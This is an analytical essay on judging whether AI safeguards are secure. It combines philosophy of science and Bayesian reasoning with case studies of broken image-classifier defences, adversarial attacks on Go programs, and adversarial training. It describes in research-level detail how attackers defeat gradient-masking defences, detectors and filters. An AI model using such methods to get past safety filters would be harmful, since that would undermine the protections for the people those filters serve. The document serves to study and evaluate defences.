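Some experts call a system insecure if a bad outcome *can* happen, whether or not it ever *will*. By that definition, a proof-of-concept attack is enough to show that the system it breaks is insecure. Herley objects that many things that can happen never do. Attackers may overlook a weakness or have an easier way in. Watching someone type a password can work, for example, but guessing it may take far less effort. People who equate "can" with "will" usually argue that attacks on computers require almost no resources. That is plausible for a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a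 chat window, but not for an attack that needs stolen parameters and weeks of computing. Nor does this definition help show that a class of systems is secure, because nobody can observe that a bad outcome is impossible.

A critic can make the claim refutable by adding limits. For example, they might predict that within a year, someone with full access and a week of computing time will get past every filter of this type that a company submits for testing. If even one filter survives the year under those conditions, the prediction is wrong.

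A proof can refute a bounded claim without the wait. Suppose the critic says that, for every classifier hardened in a certain way and every picture, some change of at most ε produces a wrong answer. A certificate is a proof that no change within ε alters the classifier's answer for a given picture. A certificate for one such classifier and one picture it classifies correctly would refute the critic's claim. This is consistent with Herley's argument, because people can check whether a safeguard meets a stated design goal even though they can't check whether it will always be safe.

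The proof doesn't show that the classifier is secure against every attack, since an attacker may exceed ε or exploit a software bug. Herley and van Oorschot say in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a formal guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". This is useful because readers can examine a short list of assumptions instead of questioning the whole system at once.

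### Improving a claim through counterexamples

Herley and van Oorschot insist that nobody can prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks, because a proof applies to a mathematical model and only observation can show how well the model fits the system. Böhme accepts this but thinks successful attacks can narrow the gap between the two. Under the proposal, developers build a safeguard and look for an attack that defeats it. They then work out why the safeguard failed, change it to stop the most general version of that attack, and start looking again. After Spectre, for instance, seL4's developers would add a requirement about timing and redo the proof.

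Böhme takes the idea from two philosophers. Karl Popper held that science advances by making bold conjectures and trying to refute them. Imre Lakatos argued that even mathematical theorems develop in this way. The main example in Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, is the conjecture that every polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

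Lakatos distinguishes several responses to a counterexample, and people respond to broken safeguards in similar ways. "Surrender" means giving up the conjecture, as when a reader writes off all text filters after one bypass. "Monster-barring" means saving the conjecture by ruling out the counterexample, for instance by saying that a hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron. A developer might likewise say, after a bypass, that it wasn't a real attack. "Exception-barring" means keeping the conjecture but no longer applying it to the problem cases.

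Lakatos's last method, "lemma-incorporation", is the closest to Böhme's loop. As the philosopher Gregory Currie explains it, the counterexample exposes a hidden assumption in the proof, which then becomes an explicit condition of the theorem. A well-known proof of the polyhedron formula removes one face and flattens the rest onto a plane. The hollow cube can't be flattened this way, so the theorem should cover only polyhedra that can. The company would do the equivalent if it discovered that its filter works only when the danger is visible in a single message, and added that condition to its claim.

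The loop doesn't remove Herley's worry, because each round adds a requirement and no round can show that an earlier requirement was unnecessary. It also doesn't tell developers when to stop. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025) expresses the hope that defences will approach a point where nobody can find a counterexample at reasonable cost. If the class is flawed, defences will never approach that point, and each repair will only lead to the next break. After five rounds, a developer needs some idea of how likely it is that the class is flawed.

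### A worked example with probabilities

*Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes between evidence that can't prove a theory and evidence that can't even make it probable. A run of breaks can't prove that a class is flawed, but it can make this probable. Suppose that before any tests, a reader considers three hypotheses, with these invented probabilities:

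- *Particular flaws* (0.6): flaws are particular to implementations, and half of all implementations are breakable, whatever their class.
- *Flawed class* (0.3): every implementation in this class is breakable, as are half of those in other classes.
- *Unattainable goal* (0.1): every safeguard of every class is breakable.

Assume for now that attackers always find a break if there is one, and that under the first hypothesis each implementation's fate is independent of the others'. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed result under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For one break, the products are

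- particular flaws: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- flawed class: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- unattainable goal: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The products sum to 0.7, so the new probabilities are about 43%, 43% and 14%. After five breaks in the same class, the product for particular flaws falls to 0.6 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.019, while the other two stay at 0.3 and 0.1.

| Evidence | Particular flaws | Flawed class | Unattainable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
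| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One break | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Five breaks in one class | 4.5% | 71.6% | 23.9% |
| The same five, and three in a second class | 1.7% | 26.8% | 71.5% |

A flaw in the whole class of safety mechanisms is no more likely to explain one break than a flaw specific to the implementation, but it is a much more likely explanation for five breaks.

In every row except the last, a flawed class is three times as likely as an unattainable goal. Under either hypothesis, every test in this class ends in a break, so such tests can't distinguish between them. Even after a thousand breaks in one class, the probability that the goal is unattainable would be no more than 25%. The ratio changes only when attackers attack another class. Three breaks in a row there have a probability of 1/8 if only the original class is flawed, but are certain if the goal is unattainable.

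The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of all implementations are breakable. If the field is young and 90% of implementations have some careless flaw, five breaks in a row are unsurprising even when nothing is wrong with the class. The probabilities are then about 47%, 40% and 13%, not far from where they started. The initial probabilities matter less. If half of all implementations are breakable, a reader who began with 85%, 10% and 5% would still reach 15%, 57% and 28% after five breaks.

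The hypotheses are also simplifications. A class of mechanisms may be weak even if some of its members can't be broken, and whether a goal is attainable depends on how it is worded.

### When five breaks count for fewer

Under the hypothesis of particular flaws, the calculation treats the five tests as separate coin tosses. Suppose instead that five companies built their filters on the same open model, and that whether the filters break depends only on a blind spot in that model. Then the filters all break or all hold, and the chance that all five break is 1/2 instead of 1/32. The five breaks count as one, so the probabilities are again 43%, 43% and 14%. If the filters were built on two such models, the five breaks count as two, and the probabilities are about 27%, 55% and 18%. Shared components are common because researchers reuse each other's code, datasets and pretrained models.

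The attacks may also depend on each other. If one team breaks all five filters with the same software, a bug like the one in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" could invalidate all five results.

Attackers choose their targets, which affects what we can infer from their successes. If they can tell in advance which filters are breakable and attack only those, every attack succeeds under all three hypotheses, so the probabilities stay at 60%, 30% and 10% however many breaks there are. But a researcher who wants attention may attack the defence with the best reputation, and breaking that one is stronger evidence against the class than breaking an average one.

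Important systems also attract more attention. Böhme suggests that the number of known flaws in a system may be a better measure of how critical it is than of how insecure it is. Demand for iPhone jailbreaks, which remove Apple's restrictions on the phone, was so high that for several years hackers needed only a few weeks to produce one for each new model, despite what Böhme considers some of the industry's most innovative defences. Böhme's *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* adds that a system with many published flaws may be much more secure than one with none. Likewise, a class of AI defences may have no published breaks only because nobody has tried to attack it.

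Publication can also favor successful attacks. Suppose ten teams attack ten filters in the same class, five succeed, and only those five publish. A reader who sees five breaks and no failures will conclude from the table that flaws in individual implementations are a very unlikely explanation. Yet five breaks in ten tests is the average result if half of all implementations are breakable. The five filters that held would also have ruled out both a flaw shared by the whole class and an unattainable goal, since the example assumes that attackers find every break there is.

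Herley and van Oorschot describe how a preference for surprising results has damaged other sciences. One large project repeated published psychology experiments and found a significant effect again in only about 40% of them. A working attack is easier to check than a psychological effect, so the main danger with attacks is probably that failed attacks go unreported. Herley and van Oorschot also complain that papers on attacks too often don't state which hypothesis the attack was meant to test.

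That omission makes it easy to choose the class afterwards. If five broken filters share six features, there are six possible flawed classes. The reader has to divide the initial 30% among them, and the five breaks don't favour any of them. To tell them apart, someone has to attack a filter that has some of the features but not others.

### What a failed attack is worth

Attackers don't find every flaw, so a failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. How strongly it supports the defence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defence was breakable.

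Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden once tried to measure the effort that a break-in takes, by asking students to breach a computer system. According to the *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting about computer assurance, the times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. If attacks on breakable filters went the same way, the chance that such a filter would survive t hours of attack would be

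e^(−t/4),

which is 78% for one hour and 5% for twelve.

If a filter starts with a 50% chance of being breakable, one hour of failed attacks lowers that chance only to 44%. Twelve hours of failed attacks lower it to about 5%.

A failed attack can also count in favour of the class. Suppose five filters in a class have been broken independently, and a sixth is then attacked without success. If the attack lasted one hour, the probability that the flaws were particular to the broken filters rises only from 4.5% to 5.1%. If it lasted twelve hours, that probability rises to about 33%, while the probability that the whole class is flawed falls from 72% to 50%, and the probability that the goal is unattainable falls from 24% to 17%. The earlier breaks don't rule out a sound class, and one thorough attack that fails can undo much of their effect.

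The hours count only if the attacker spends them on something that could work. Herley and van Oorschot cite the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of 12 studies that derive secret keys from biological data, found that several treated passing a set of randomness tests as evidence of cryptographic strength. Those aren't severe tests of strength, because an output can look random even if an attacker can reproduce it. The evidence fully supported none of the 24 security claims that the audit examined.

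Regehr's compiler tests were much more severe. Csmith found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler the team tested but none in CompCert's, even though the team used about six years of processor time looking for cases where CompCert produced wrong code. Csmith had found such errors everywhere else, so its failure to find them in CompCert is hard to blame on the tool. An attack on an AI safeguard needs a similar check, because the failure of an attack against a new defence means very little if that attack has never broken anything.

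The effort needed to break a system can be measured in money instead of hours. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme asks developers to report their failures to find attacks instead of claiming that their defences are effective, and treats an unclaimed reward as evidence that breaking a system would cost at least the sum on offer. That holds only if capable people knew about the reward and had no better buyer. In his 2024 paper, Böhme reports that brokers pay $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete set of exploits that gives lasting control of an Android phone or iPhone. If a phone maker offered $10,000 for such a set and nobody claimed it, that would be very weak evidence that the phone is secure.

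Popper refused to say that surviving severe tests justifies accepting a theory, even tentatively. Cryptographers have to be more practical because they need to choose a cipher. Schneier says the most they can claim for one is that many smart people have spent many hours trying to break it and failed. Someone smarter, with more time, might still succeed. A failed attack on an AI safeguard carries similar weight only if the attackers report who tried, with what access and methods, and for how long.

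## When one break exposes a flaw shared by a whole class

The calculations above ignore why each defence failed. Researchers who know why need fewer breaks to judge a whole class of defences, because they can predict which others will fail in the same way and which will hold, and then test that prediction.

One break can be used to infer that a whole class of defences is vulnerable only if people can recognise the supposed flaw in a defence before anyone has broken it. If "has the flaw" just means that an attack succeeded, no result could count against the claim that every defence with the flaw is breakable.

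### Nine defences and their gradients

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers use gradients. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is), and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. After hundreds or thousands of such steps, all within the limit ε, the label usually changes. Gradient masking makes the gradients useless for this, so the standard attack no longer finds adversarial examples, even though they still exist within the limit.

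In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) investigated how many new defences owed their good results to masking gradients. They examined the nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of the nine defences masked gradients, in three ways.

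*Shattered gradients* occur when part of the defence has no slope, or a wrong one. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of digits. With ten digits, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 doesn't change the digits, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But going from 0.69 to 0.71 adds another 1, and that change is within the usual limit of about 0.031 (8/255) per pixel. The attacker can still change what the network receives, but the gradient doesn't show which changes help. Athalye and colleagues solved this by running each picture through the real encoding but computing the gradient from a smooth approximation of it. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but they are good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

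*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness in the defence. One defence resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging gradients over many draws. The paper that proposed the defence had called such an attack "computationally impossible". In that paper's strongest test, the classifier still got 32.8% of pictures right, and averaging reduced that to zero.

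*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence passes the picture through a long chain of computations. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model to make each picture slightly more typical before it reaches the classifier. The gradient through such a chain is a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, the product is about 0.00003 if each factor is 0.9, and nearly 14,000 if each is 1.1. Gradients this small or large are little use to an attacker, but the attacker can replace the chain's gradient with a simpler one, or search only among pictures that the chain would leave unchanged.

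Masking also leaves signs that a reader can look for in a published evaluation:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access
- an attack with no limit on the size of the changes still fails on some pictures
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none
- a larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful

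The paper on thermometer encoding contained one of these signs. A model that combined the encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack, which should have been weaker.

| Defence | Masking | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as compression | shattered | 0% |
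| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | shattered | 5% |
| Random removal of neurons | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | 15% |

The rows use different images and limits, so they don't rank the defences, but they do show that masking and failure went together. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven masking defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken, and they couldn't refute the claims for the other two. If masking were unrelated to weakness, seven masking labels assigned at random among the nine defences would match the seven broken ones one time in 36. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the people who identified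 the masking also designed the attacks, so these weren't blind predictions.

The seven defenses have little else in common. Sorting them by technique would put a brightness code, a random resizer and a generative model in separate classes, with one or two breaks in each. Classing them by gradient masking instead groups them together and also shows which defenses belong outside the group. Six years later, masking again made the first test of "Ensemble everything everywhere" misleading.

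Knowing that a defence belongs to the class isn't enough to tell how weak it is. Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the closest one that its generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged, so the principle gives no protection. The real program finds the closest picture only approximately, and its errors spoiled more than half of the attacks, which made it a stronger defence than the perfect version would be. A defence can also be weak without masking gradients. Cascade adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of only 16% against changes limited to about half the usual size, where ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70%.

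### Ten detectors and a theorem

By 2017, many attempts to make classifiers label attacked pictures correctly had failed, and some researchers had turned to what looked like an easier task: building detectors that reject suspicious pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but not its parameters. The fully informed attacker beat all ten. Five of them gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

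The causes that Carlini and Wagner found differed in scope. One detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and attacked pictures of handwritten digits. The difference came from the margins of the pictures, where the pixels in that collection are nearly always exactly zero and typical attacks had made them slightly positive. This explanation predicted that the difference would disappear in colour photographs, and that an attacker could get past the detector by leaving alone the part of the signal it relied on. Carlini and Wagner confirmed both. The diagnosis was correct, but it concerned a quirk of one dataset, so it gives no reason to doubt detectors that look at something else.

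A broader cause is that several of the detectors were themselves neural networks, trained to tell attacked pictures from ordinary ones. An attacker can treat the classifier and the detector as one larger classifier with an extra label, "attack", and search for a picture that gets any wrong label other than "attack". One such detector caught 98.5% of attacked pictures when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Adding a second network doesn't remove the original problem, because the same method can fool both.

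It can be as hard to identify which feature made a defence hold up as which feature made one break. Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked, the most resistant ran the classifier about thirty times with random neurons switched off, and rejected pictures if the answers varied. Their first attack tailored to it failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. A better attack succeeded 98% of the time, though on colour photographs it needed changes about five times larger than before, which were still invisible. They concluded that this was the only detector of the ten that wasn't completely broken, and that randomness was the most promising direction for future work. A year later, Athalye and colleagues attacked two classifiers that relied on randomness and reduced their accuracy to zero.

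Ten broken detectors still don't explain why detection should be hard in general. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a reason in the form of a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another. Call a detector robust for a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and if, for every altered picture within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2. Given an altered picture x′, the classifier works as follows:

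1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. Call this picture z and use its label.

The search always finds something, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The label is also correct. Since distances obey the triangle inequality,

D(x, z) ≤ D(x, x′) + D(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

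and within ε of x the detector never accepts a picture and mislabels it. A detector that is robust at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is robust at 4/255. Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

This classifier is unusable in practice because its second step has to search an enormous space of pictures, which is intractable when the detector is a neural network. But the construction needs no training data beyond what went into the detector. Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, and knows of no way to make them more robust by letting them run longer. A slow classifier far more robust than any existing one would therefore also be a breakthrough.

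Tramèr then examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% on small colour pictures against changes of total size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Such claims are much more likely to be wrong than to reflect huge, unreported advances in classification, because most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

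The theorem lets people apply what they have learned about one class of defence to another, though it doesn't prove that any of the 12 is broken. If robust classification has remained hard despite years of effort, detection at twice the distance should be about as hard, and a detector that appears to do much better needs an explanation. Certified defences, whose accuracy figures are proven, fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considers reaches 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255.

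Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust classifier yields an equally slow robust detector, so progress on either problem would mean progress on the other. The result compares the difficulty of the two problems but doesn't show whether either can be solved. It also doesn't cover attacks such as sticking a printed patch over part of a scene, because the proof requires attacks to be limited by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and these aren't.

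### Thirteen defences without a common flaw

After the 2018 results, researchers proposing defences began to test them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen of the new defences, all accepted at three leading conferences. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, taking only one when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. They published results for every defence they had selected, so the sample wasn't limited to successful attacks. Nearly all of the thirteen papers had included adaptive attacks, but the team still brought every defence well below its claimed accuracy using only well-known techniques.

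All thirteen defences failed, but most of the underlying ideas were tested only once, so the result doesn't show whether a better version of any of them would work. No single attack would have worked on all of the defences, and the team didn't trace the failures to one weakness in how the defences worked. The shared flaw was inadequate testing, as many researchers had reused an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Readers therefore have good grounds to distrust the accuracy figures in other papers with similar tests.

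Tramèr and colleagues say they are not claiming that the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever". They allow that some versions may improve robustness, but say that anyone who claims such an improvement must support it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

One of the thirteen did test an older diagnosis, the 2018 account of gradient masking. This defence, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can make the output jump. Its creators designed it to mask gradients and published it in 2020, so it had no part in shaping the 2018 account. That account predicts that such a defence will look stronger than it is, and this one did.

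The thirteen defenses also provide a check on the reduction from detection to classification. Three of them are among the 14 detectors that Tramèr later examined with the reduction. For two, the claimed results implied an implausibly good classifier. The third, *The Odds are Odd*, claimed 66% accuracy at a distance where claims of up to 79% would pass as plausible, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it. A detector whose claims pass as plausible therefore still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

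How much we can learn from a break depends partly on how much effort it took. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack on a defence that plants a hidden weakness in a classifier during training. The defence's creators expect attackers' searches to settle on this weakness, which leaves a recognisable trace. They measure success by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. The defence had scored at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, and Carlini lowered the baseline version's AUC to 0.02 in two and a half hours.

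The attack was ordinary gradient descent with a well-chosen loss. A first version had already lowered the score to 0.46, and Carlini couldn't explain why it worked when the defence's creators had tried the same formula without success. Carlini writes that such breaks offer "few generalizable lessons other than that one particular idea does not work". Even that lesson may be too broad here, because the creators responded by adding randomness and more layers to the defence, and Carlini didn't test the new version.

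### Looking for the cause in Go programs

Researchers studying programs that play the board game Go tested more directly how far a weakness extends, by changing the suspected causes and attacking again. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could query KataGo's neural network but couldn't see its parameters. The first attacking program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (choosing moves without looking ahead). It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This flaw was narrow enough to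 remove with one rule. After the team stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The team trained a new attacker against the patched program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

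Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and should hardly ever beat such programs. The rates also understate how widespread the weakness is, because the attacker had been trained against KataGo's replies. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned to make the ring capture unaided, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people then used the method against several more programs. An attack that doesn't adapt to its target can therefore transfer poorly even when the defences share the flaw.

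KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a ring capture was under way. This almost entirely stopped the original attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, it won 47% of games against the updated program searching 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by testing three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a different type of neural network. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

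| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | ring capture | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | different ring capture | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | ring capture | 65,536 | 78% |

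In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This is a separate flaw, so removing the weakness to ring captures wouldn't have made the program robust. The other attacks are all variations on the ring capture. People who can defend against one variation can easily handle the rest, but the programs learned to stop the attacks they had seen without learning a general defense. Each round of training produced a program that usually beat all earlier attackers but lost to the next one.

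The defences did increase the computing power needed for a successful attack. The attacker that won 81% of games in the table needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program, but it won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. The attacker that won 42% at the higher setting had used 26%. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

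The third defence tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. All of the vulnerable programs whose design was public used such networks, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it only on games it had played against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from the older programs' games. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an attacker that the team had adapted to it. The original attacker, which hadn't been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at a lower search setting.

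So convolutional networks can't be the whole cause, although Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might not have the weakness. The remaining cause they suspect is self-play, which means training a program on games against itself. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never learn what happens when somebody attacks a ring. They didn't test this explanation by training a program another way.

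A later result suggests that self-play is not the only cause and that the type of network matters after all. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network lowered the probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so the convolutional one was vulnerable without any self-play. Perhaps large rings are too rare in ordinary games, whether between humans or in self-play, for a network to learn how they work.

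This was a static test, because Ju and colleagues used existing games and didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's training on ring positions also stopped the original attacker, but failed against a retrained one. KataGo's main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026. Given the vision transformer result, the switch alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone. Checking would require training a new attacker against the new networks.

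## Defences dismissed because their early versions broke

The idea behind a defence may still work even if every repaired version has broken so far, as happened with the Go programs. Image classifiers provide at least two examples of ideas that succeeded after early failures. Adversarial training failed in its first form, but the strongest classifiers on the main public leaderboard now use it. Random noise failed in several forms before researchers turned it into a defence with a proof.

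### The cheap version of adversarial training

Adversarial training was at first too slow to be practical, because developers had to run a long search to make each attacked training picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it affordable with an attack that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the classifier behaves roughly like a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large even when ε is small.

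Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures of handwritten digits. Its error rate on pictures attacked the same way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or 90%, depending on the type of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out when the network sums its inputs, so the noisy pictures were rarely difficult to classify.

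The 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Kurakin and colleagues then introduced an attack that takes several smaller steps, and one-step training gave no useful protection against it. When Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to one-step training in *Fast is better than free* (2020), they wrote that researchers had "long dismissed" it.

### What Mądry and colleagues changed

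Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a statement of what training should achieve. Let θ be the network's parameters and δ the attacker's change to a picture x with label y. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ may change no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that does the most damage. The outer minimisation is the developer's problem: choose parameters that keep even this worst damage small. If the worst loss is small enough for a picture, no allowed attack on that picture can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

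One-step training solves the inner problem badly because it assumes the loss changes linearly all the way to the limit ε and takes a single step there. This is often accurate enough for small ε. For larger ε, Mądry and colleagues found that the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that one-step attacks produce but remained defenceless against multi-step attacks.

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with a short search. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the search started from a random point within that limit and took seven steps of 2/255, trimming any change that exceeded the limit. Earlier researchers had considered it intractable to find the most damaging change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks were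 far apart but nearly equal in height, which suggested that a short search usually finds a change about as damaging as any that a gradient attack could find. The experiment couldn't rule out rare, much higher peaks.

The resulting classifier got 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. The same network reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures when trained without attacks. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack, however, learned nothing useful and gave every picture the same label. A researcher who had tried the right method on a small network could easily have concluded that it didn't work.

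Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the networks. Their claims held up in 2018 tests by Athalye and colleagues, which also support the idea that the inner attack matters most. When the creators of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training, they used their own attack for the inner step. A better attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced the combination's robust accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which left the network vulnerable to theirs.

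### One-step training returns

Multi-step training is slow because each training picture needs several extra gradient calculations, so Wong and colleagues went back to the one-step version. They had noticed that a faster method, "free" adversarial training, worked even though it also used large single steps. One difference from the one-step version was that it started each attack from the change made to the previous picture instead of from zero. That change has nothing to do with the new picture, so they guessed that any non-zero start might work.

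They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, using a 50-step attack with ten random restarts:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
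| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Adding a random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%, but too large a step brought it back to zero. Wong and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network's robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during training. An earlier team had also tried a random start, with a more restricted range and a different step size, but its networks hadn't withstood full-strength attacks. This type of defence therefore had both useful and useless versions, which differed by a couple of settings.

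Since a high score can come from a weak attack, Wong and colleagues also calculated the exact robustness of two small networks for handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the one-step network withstood every possible attack on 96.8% of pictures, and the multi-step network did so on 96.7%. Later testing also supports the CIFAR-10 result. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on a robustness-testing tool, lists the 2020 model at 43.21% on a public leaderboard, slightly below the original figure.

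But the claim that one-step training is as good as multi-step training was too strong. In the table, seven steps did about five points better than the best one-step version. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a larger gap at a limit of 16/255, where one step with a random start gave 22.24% and ten steps gave 30.65%. It also disputes Wong and colleagues' explanation that the random start helped by exposing the network to more varied attacks. It finds that variety isn't crucial, and that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, which makes the straight-slope approximation more accurate.

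Zhang and colleagues cite both multi-step training and the revived one-step version as ideas that researchers had "incorrectly dismissed".

### From random noise to a certificate

Noise had also performed poorly as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with noise barely helped, and Athalye and colleagues completely defeated the randomised classifiers they attacked. A reader judging by these results alone had good reason to dismiss noise.

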